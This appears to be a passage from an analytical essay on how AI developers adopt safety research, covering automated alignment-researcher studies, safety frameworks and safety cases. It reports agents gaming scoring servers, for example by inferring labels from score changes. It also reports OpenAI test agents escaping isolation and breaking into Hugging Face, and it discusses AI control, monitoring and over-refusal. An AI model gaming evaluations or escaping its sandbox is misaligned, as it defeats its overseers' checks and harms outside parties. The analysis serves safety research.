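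Shah therefore advised outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic, though he thinks they do care about safety. Someone who wants a company to adopt a method should explain exactly what its engineers need to do and why this won't harm their other goals. As an employee, Shah has a reason to blame complexity where a critic might blame priorities. Both explanations can be true, because a company with room for only a few safety changes has also decided how many engineers to assign to them.

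Filters outside the model, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, are easier to change than the weights. Shah said that Google mostly uses such filters to react to safety problems in released models, and that they can target specific prompts but cannot solve every problem.

Even a simple technique can be hard to put into production. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to flag signs of problems such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Neel Nanda, who leads one of Google DeepMind's interpretability teams, called probes "really simple" and "really boring" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Yet Google DeepMind said that adding them to production was quite a complex change, because they affect many parts of the system that runs Gemini. The team credited the company's safety framework with getting work on such protections started well before Google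 needed them.

A method that changes the weights has to be applied at the right stage of training. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning contributed less, which surprised the researchers. They warned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. A developer could therefore spend months adding a fix at a stage that has little influence on the behaviour, or copy a rival's successful method and find that it has much less effect in its own training process.

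Training schedules probably add to the delay. Suppose a company starts a major training run every six months. A finding that arrives at a random time waits three months on average for the next run, and almost six if it has just missed one. If 12 safety changes are ready and the company can fit three into each run, the last three must wait for the fourth run, 18 months after the first. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a queue could form even if managers approved every change, and how publishing more findings would lengthen it.

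Realistic tests also take computing power that the company could use for products. OpenAI, for instance, put three copies of a model through reasoning training to check alignment pretraining. Companies rarely disclose how they divide computing power between safety tests and other work, so outsiders can't tell how long such tests are delayed.

The work may also fall between teams, which Redwood Research guessed was the cause of the similar lapses at Anthropic. Because too few people do this sort of work, Shah's team has changed whom it looks for. Over the previous year or two, it had increasingly needed software engineers willing to install the obvious safeguard, and fewer researchers looking for the ideal one.

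Some resistance to new methods is useful. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, many researchers wanted to add alignment papers to pretraining data so that models would get better at helping with alignment research. Most now prefer to filter such papers out, because they worry that a model could learn to play the malicious AI the papers describe or to evade the safeguards. A company that had promised to follow the earlier advice would now have to break its promise or keep doing something its own researchers think harmful.

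### Research from inside and outside the company

A company's own researchers can test a method on the real training process and ask colleagues which requirements it might break. This is probably one reason Anthropic adopted its own methods so quickly. Shah described company safety teams as probably the biggest influence on the technical steps developers take to make AI systems safe. Companies also increasingly do safety research that might once have taken place at universities, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

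Employing alignment researchers does not ensure that a developer adopts their results quickly. For years, Google DeepMind's alignment team avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because working on them took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future risks. By July 2026 the team had changed its approach, and a group called Deep Alignment was working closely with the Gemini teams to get its projects into production. The team now thinks progress on current models has a good chance of carrying over to the models that will speed up AI research.

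Outside research can influence a company by giving it a way to think about something it already plans to do. Shah said Redwood Research's work on AI control had helped Google DeepMind more than any other external work. Google had always intended to monitor its systems. Redwood contributed a distinction between models a developer can trust and models it can't, and a way to compare the safety and usefulness of different monitoring arrangements. Google could use these ideas without retraining a model, whereas an outsider's training method would have to pass all the checks Shah described.

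Companies also influence outside research before it is finished. Google DeepMind's team has advised on more than 70 outside projects in two years. A result from one of these projects may reach Google's engineers sooner than an equally good one from a project the team did not advise, though nobody has published a comparison.

Safety research at AI companies concentrates on a few topics. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback accounted for 31 papers, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) for 19, robustness to unusual inputs for ten, and safety evaluations for nine. These four topics made up 86% of the total. Only one paper was about deliberately creating misaligned models to study them,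 and none covered AI control or the risks from interactions between AI systems.

Delaney and colleagues also examined what companies stand to gain from researching each topic. Research on human feedback makes products more useful and prevents embarrassing replies, so it is unsurprising that it came first. They did not expect companies' incentives to grow much for studying deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems or designs that are safe from the start, and suggested that these topics might need outside funding.

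A company may use research on a topic it has published little about. The sample contained no company papers on AI control, but 17 months after the sample ended, Shah expected Google DeepMind to rely on AI control when arguing that Gemini is safe for use inside the company. The counts also favour topics that are easy to publish. Interpretability papers reveal little that an attacker could use, but a paper on how to defeat a safeguard might reveal more.

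*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* surveyed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, up to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, persuasion and misinformation. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. University researchers also have little access to data on how people use released models, which makes such problems hard for them to study.

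### Findings that companies keep to themselves

A developer cannot adopt a rival's finding without hearing about it. The post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects statements from current and former employees of the same three companies. The statements leave little doubt that each company keeps some safety research internal, but the employees disagree about how much and why.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a much larger body of work, mainly on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention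 to existential risk. Gao acknowledged that his own freedom to publish might not be typical.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind places a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considers strategic, and that researchers must convince several colleagues before they can publish. Former staff said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. Two Anthropic researchers separately described a more open policy. One said the company publishes safety research even when this hurts it commercially, but both said some work stays internal, partly because writing a paper takes time.

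Developers leave some safety work unpublished for ordinary reasons. Engineers who adapt a known method to a company's systems may have nothing new to publish. Google DeepMind's team said in 2026 that most of its work on developing safeguards for severe risks is unpublished. A company may also reasonably withhold details that would help someone bypass its safeguards, or a safety technique that would make every developer's models more capable.

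Companies may also withhold results for commercial reasons. A company might want to be the only one with a reliable product, or to be ready for a future law before its rivals. It might also hide a method that works but costs too much, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. No employee quoted in the post reported such a case. If companies do hide these methods, the published record will understate the cost of alignment, because the most expensive methods will be missing.

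There is better evidence of such behaviour among makers of self-driving cars. In an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the industry said their companies regarded safety knowledge from crashes as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share it. Unlike chatbot developers, these companies have to show that their product is safe before they can sell rides, so safety knowledge helps them reach the market sooner. AI developers would have a stronger reason to keep their safety findings secret if the law required similar proof from them.

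Secrecy also makes measured adoption lags too short. If a company holds a paper back for six months, its rivals may learn of the result six months later, but a lag counted from publication leaves out that delay. Employees can shorten the wait by talking to friends at other companies. A former OpenAI researcher said that breakthroughs tend to spread this way, though this mainly helps developers based near one another.

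### When only cautious developers adopt

As long as safeguards are voluntary, new safety research could leave the least careful developers with the most capable systems. This argument assumes that cautious developers adopt more of the new safeguards and lose time to extra tests and repairs, while reckless developers skip them and release sooner. The reckless developers would then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research. Each finding that only cautious developers adopt would put them further behind.

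Developers have a commercial reason to adopt a safety method quickly when it also improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research, but it made models so much more pleasant to use that a company without it would have lost customers.

Developers may not adopt a measure, or apply it consistently, even when it is easy and inexpensive. Inoculation prompting is simple, but it is unclear whether any company other than Anthropic uses it. Even careful developers have accidentally let graders see models' written reasoning, although preventing this takes little effort. Small costs can also add up. Ten safeguards that each raise the cost of running a model by 3% would together raise it by about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34).

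*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a reputation for safety could win customers, especially companies. A commenter objected that he would choose a supplier whose model behaved well in his own business, but would not pay extra to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because everyone shares that risk whichever supplier he chooses. The reply was that these concerns overlap, because a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own purposes costs the customer money and is also a sign that worse may follow. Market pressure should therefore encourage companies to prevent misbehaviour that customers notice. It gives them much less reason to adopt safeguards against rare disasters, and it can work against safety when customers like the bad behaviour, as many people like flattery.

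The argument is strongest for safeguards that are expensive and invisible to customers, such as long tests before release. Even for these, its prediction that less cautious developers will pull ahead has not come true so far. The leading developers have models of similar ability despite their different attitudes to safety. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because a self-reinforcing lead might take time to appear.

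Leike thought that companies in a highly competitive market could not sustain large alignment taxes unless someone enforced the same standards on all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise calls for stronger incentives and accountability, on the grounds that better methods alone will not get developers to adopt good practice. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its safeguards will effectively protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. If Gemini refuses to help someone build a weapon, that person can try a model from a company with weaker safeguards.

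## What must be checked before an automated result is used in production?

Developers already have more safety findings than they can easily fit into their models, and AI agents may soon produce many more. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies of automated alignment researchers. In each study, Claude-based agents beat human researchers on a chosen measure within days, and Anthropic then tried the approach on one of its commercial models. These trials give some early evidence of how well automated findings carry over to production training.

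### A high score on small models

The April study dealt with weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for supervising AI systems more capable than people, which people may have to do later. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter model as the student. The student had to learn from the teacher's unreliable labels alone which of two chatbot answers was better.

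Their measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 60% has a PGR of 0, one that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5, and one that scores 80% has a PGR of 1.

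Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 agent-hours. In the invented example, the student would be right 64.6% of the time at the researchers' PGR and 79.4% of the time at the agents'. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

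The agents could send their answers to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Testing the methods on other tasks was a fairer check. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This second method relied on the student's guesses from before training, which were much poorer for code.

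Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and its own data on which answers people find helpful. The score rose by half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary called this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed. But the full account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one of the top methods, with a PGR of 0.78. Going by that account, Anthropic has not published a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

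The method Anthropic tried estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the student's own preferences. On Anthropic's production data, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these preferences badly, because they asked the model to choose A or B without letting it reason first. One failed attempt with one method doesn't show that the agents' ideas are useless in production. But experiments on the small models could not have revealed this problem, because it came from the production model and its data.

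Wen and colleagues concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they work on. Some of this was cheating. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also changed single answers and inferred the correct label from the change in score. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

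A method that passes all these tests still has to suit the company's hardware and existing software. Wen and colleagues list both requirements as open problems for using such agents at production scale, because neither can be captured in a single score that an agent can try to raise.

### Ten failures and stricter tests

The second study came out on 28 August 2026 as Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The revised version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

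The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an openly available model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and started again.

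Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. If the untrained model scored 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method had closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its combined score is zero.

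The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate copy of Claude enforced these rules by reading each program before it ran. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

Under these rules the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic. Three further tests checked whether the gains were real:

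- On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- The gains held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger than the originals.
- In audits with Anthropic's tool Petri, the trained models did better for almost every failure and length of conversation.

The Petri audits are the strictest of the three because the researchers did not use them to make any choices, but they had already used the unseen benchmark to choose which method to test further.

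Scoring each method on several benchmarks made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where the model got worse. A developer that saw only the first result would have greatly overestimated how well the method defends against prompt injection.

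### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

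The comparison favored the agents over the human researchers, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct one. The human researchers submitted a written proposal and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the study compares the best of these with the human ideas. Because scores are noisy, the best of 150 will usually look better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the tests of general ability, though a single trial run might have shown the researchers what to fix.

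Anthropic's figures on deception should also be read with care. The agents closed 85% of the gap and the proposals of six human researchers closed an average of 20%, but Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The study is more convincing about how to divide the work between experts and agents. The agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the results were similar. If a failure already has good benchmarks, a company may gain little by having experts suggest where the agents should begin. The experts' time is probably better spent on the benchmarks and on checking the agents' results.

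### The trial on an early Claude Opus 4.8

For the trial closest to production, Anthropic started with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised training on alignment data, but not most of the company's usual alignment training. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, to imitate a future in which existing models help to align their successors. The agent could create training data but not invent new training procedures, and it had to reduce all ten failures at once.

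In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap, as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This was a much better result than in the April trial on Sonnet 4, but the two trials tested different problems, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the agents had improved.

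The 65% figure probably overstates the agent's success somewhat. The agent was trying to improve its results on Petri, which was also used to judge its success, so the trial had no equivalent of the unseen benchmark in the small-model experiments. Anthropic's usual training also has to do more than reduce ten failures. In its summary, Anthropic described the agent's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that comparison would be fair only if the two did the same job.

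Anthropic has not reported using any method from either study in a released model. The released Opus 4.8 went through the company's normal alignment training, and the agent's version served only as a comparison. The full delay between result and adoption therefore can't yet be measured for either study.

### Checks that the experiments left out

A developer would first want to know whether the improvement lasts. In the small-model experiments, the agents' training came last, so no later training could undo it. In production, a model may go through long reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks after its alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive this. Earlier work on alignment pretraining gives reason to doubt it, since that method's effect shrank after post-training. Moving the new method to the end of training would avoid this problem but could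 damage skills that the model had just learned.

Damage to other skills is hard to rule out even in the published results. The rejection rule excluded a method only if its drop on a test was clearly larger than the noise, which in practice meant roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered their models' instruction-following scores. For five failures, the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. If the methods had no real effect on this skill, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,024. The ten results are not fully independent, since some share a starting model, but a real loss seems likely.

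A loss of that size would be a considerable alignment tax, and the experiments measured only three general abilities. They did not test the agents' methods for speed or in other languages, two of the many requirements Shah listed for Gemini.

Models can also become less helpful in ways that look like safety. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, scoring all ten safety dimensions together. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on a combined scale but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check reached 22. Of the 73 versions the researchers rejected, 69 refused too much. The researchers had expected this problem and built a test for it, but there would be no such test for a side effect that nobody expected.

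Benchmarks miss some dangerous behaviour too. Chen and colleagues audited four methods with different benchmark rankings for deception and four for prompt injection. On deception, a mid-ranked method did as well in the Petri audit as the top-ranked one, scoring 5.4 against 5.7 on a ten-point scale where lower is better. On prompt injection, the top-ranked method was only slightly ahead. Eight methods are too few to establish a pattern, but a top benchmark ranking may bring little extra safety in a wider range of situations.

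Rare behaviour is even harder to check for. Each audit in the week-long experiment covered 548 conversations. If a model did something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations, such an audit would have about a 5% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999^548). A commercial model has far more conversations, so its users would encounter the behaviour that the audit missed.

Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet. Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions in invented dilemmas and greater vulnerability to jailbreaks. Identifying a problem was not enough to fix it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training Claude on examples of good behaviour that closely matched one of the company's tests reduced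 the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%.

### When many results share one mistake

Running more agents produces more results, but these may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute make this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the research. Instead, they worry about honest mistakes that survive review and lead a company to release a dangerous model.

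People can verify success on crisp tasks, such as writing a working program. On fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model, the criteria are unclear and experts may disagree. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, and training agents to win human approval on these would remove only the mistakes that people notice.

A company can also make mistakes when it combines its evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. All ten may rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do, so if that theory is wrong, they fail together. A company that counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence would then be too confident that the risk is low, even if each paper was careful and correct about its own uncertainty.

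A standard statistical formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* equally noisy measurements have a correlation of *r* between each pair, their average is as informative as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten results are as informative as 2.7 independent results, a hundred are as informative as 3.3, and a thousand add almost nothing more. The 0.3 is invented for this example. In real research nobody knows the correlation, which is a large part of the difficulty.

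Human scientists also make correlated mistakes, because they share training, methods and fashions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for agents that share weights, training data and a training process. Reviewers may also have far more papers to read, and so less time to notice what the papers have in common.

In Anthropic's experiments, agents often proposed similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, and the variety was gone after about 20 methods. The agents could read one another's results, so they may simply have agreed on what worked. Even so, 150 similar attempts do not count as that many independent confirmations that an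 approach is sound.

The checking had a similar weakness because Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code and looked for cheating, and another Claude model was both auditor and judge in the Petri audits of the small models. If these models share a blind spot, for instance about what counts as deception, none of them would correct it. The study did not show that they share one. The public benchmarks reduce the risk, particularly those that score answers by a fixed rule.

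Chen and colleagues reply that the problem is much smaller for failures that can be measured well, because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. An agent can't succeed by writing a persuasive paper if the trained model still fails the test. This is a good answer to the concern about mistakes that please human reviewers. In the first version of their study, they described a benchmark as objective, in contrast to a fallible human. In the revised version, they claim only that pre-specified tests replace open-ended human judgement.

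The narrower claim is easier to defend, because people still choose the benchmarks and decide what a good score means for a deployed model. Bowkis and colleagues classify the April study as an early stage of automation, in which people make most of these judgement calls. The two groups therefore agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Automated research can be trustworthy on a failure that has several good tests, such as prompt injection, and still be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe overall.

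Success on measurable failures also does not show that agents can manage research that has no set score. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who co-wrote a test of agents on open-ended research, reported that the agents abandoned promising leads too early and neglected outside feedback. According to Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*, the test covered only two papers and involved some subjective choices.

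### Parallel tests, human judgement and full training runs

Many of these checks need only computing power. A company can repeat an experiment in parallel with new random seeds, other benchmarks and other small models, and AI agents could do much of this replication. Other checks depend on people or on training runs of a fixed length, so adding agents speeds them up much less.

| Check | What it needs | What limits its speed |
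|---|---|---|
| Does the result repeat on other benchmarks and small models? | Computing power | Very little, since tests can run side by side |
| Did the agent cheat? | Automated monitors, and people to inspect what they may miss | The amount of human inspection |
| Do the benchmarks reflect behaviour that matters in use? | Human judgement | The number of qualified reviewers |
| Does the gain survive later reinforcement learning? | A long training run | The length of the run |
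| Does the model misbehave during tasks that last for days? | Many long trials | The length of each trial |
| Is the evidence as a whole good enough for release? | Human judgement | The slowest of the other checks |

A company with enough computing power can test each promising method on a separate copy of the model. But methods that work separately can interfere with one another when combined. A developer that wants to adopt ten methods has 45 pairs to consider, as well as larger combinations. The developer therefore needs to test the final combination too, as OpenAI learned from its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

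Long trials could become more important as models improve. The agents in the August study could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and little time to score. But Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. They worry that alignment research would then advance more slowly than research on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

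People can still review individual methods without much difficulty. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. Checking the tests takes more work. Before admitting a benchmark to the August study, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses, and they expect to need new benchmarks as models become too capable for the old ones. Wen and colleagues also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify. Reviewers would then need more time for each method while also having more methods to review.

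## How do findings change company safety frameworks?

A developer that trusts a finding can turn it into a standing rule, so that applying it to the next release doesn't depend on someone remembering it. The leading developers publish their most important standing rules in safety frameworks, which are voluntary unless a law requires them.

Most frameworks use tests for dangerous capabilities to trigger safeguards. The developer names a capability in advance, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its new models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer must add stronger safeguards before going further.

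### From a proposal to twelve frameworks

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year, so the idea became company policy in less than nine months. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025.

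METR now counts 12 frameworks, the same total Williams and Freund gave in March 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. By that count, at least four of the 16 companies still had no framework a year after their deadline.

A framework can exist long before it changes how a developer protects a model. Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first activated it in May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy. The delay was partly intended, because ASL-3 applied only to models more capable than those of 2023.

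The policy influenced research in the meantime. When announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had developed its filters to meet the ASL-3 standard. The Constitutional Classifiers paper came out 16 months after the first policy, so here the requirement came before the finding and gave researchers a reason to look for it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels too. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, more than two years after its first framework. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed its new flagship model, Astra, at the Critical level, the first time it had placed any model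 there.

Anthropic found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. It admits that its uncertainty gives it a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

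### Safety cases

Tests can reveal a dangerous capability, but good results don't show that a model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, October 2024) suggested that AI developers borrow the safety case from aviation and nuclear power. In a safety case, the developer has to explain how its evidence supports the claim that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, so that reviewers can look for weak steps in the argument.

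Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence a company would probably need to argue that a model will not sabotage the company's research. The company could restrict what the model can reach and review the code it writes. It could also test whether the model is able to cause damage unnoticed, monitor what it does, and look for signs that it tends to deceive people. A reviewer could ask whether these protections would all fail for the same reason.

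Anthropic's policy drew on safety cases in the same month that Buhl and colleagues published their paper. In the version of 15 October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because its best tests changed too often. It instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. The company and the researchers were probably drawing on the same earlier discussions, so the lag of zero months is weak evidence about the paper's influence.

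OpenAI took longer to make a public commitment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, 23 months after the paper by Buhl and colleagues, and proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants.

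*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI's proposal extended the idea to training, when the model has no users yet but may already be able to do damage.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Developers should also attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how employees or customers use the finished model.

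Another recommendation is that developers keep graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. OpenAI had already let graders see it by accident. Making this recommendation part of a safety case could help, because someone would have to confirm before each run that the graders can't see the reasoning.

The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These rules would make clear who is responsible for such checks. Redwood Research suspected that this responsibility had been unclear at Anthropic.

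On 18 November, 51 days after the proposal, OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. In September the company had distinguished ordinary safety documentation from full safety cases, so it may have introduced only the documentation while still working towards full safety cases.

### What Anthropic withdrew

Under Anthropic's previous safety policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this requirement. Anthropic still recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at a higher threshold, when a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, but it doesn't promise to make that argument itself.

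Anthropic had described its old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers took this to mean that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The new policy, published 29 months after the first version, drops that language, and this change attracted the most attention. Stronger protection against model theft by foreign governments, previously a commitment, is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

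Anthropic's main reason is that one company's restraint may not reduce total risk. If it paused and its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that governments had acted slowly and that some of its planned safeguards might be impossible for a single company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

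Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Such a rule can make a company's risk assessments less honest, because the people who interpret the tests know the consequences of a bad result.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will delay until its own are as good. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where several companies have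 similarly capable models and some are less careful.

The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version allowed it to lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he concedes that people could easily have thought it was a binding promise.

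Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless from any AI company. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They now see it more favourably because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

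Anthropic now also publishes a list of safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only its employees use, which no other leading developer did in a structured way at the time. An outside expert has to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place, so the rewrite did not make any existing model less protected.

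Anthropic withdrew a promise about future models, which was easy to publish but may have been very hard to keep. A record of adoption compiled in January 2026 would have correctly listed the promise as adopted. For commitments that a company has not yet had to honour, the record therefore needs an end date as well as a start date. It also needs regular checking, since Anthropic issued three more versions of its framework by 26 May.

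### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents were supposed to be isolated, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were largely trying to cheat on the tests by finding solutions online. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

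Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked its agents to the break-in the next day. OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public on 21 July.

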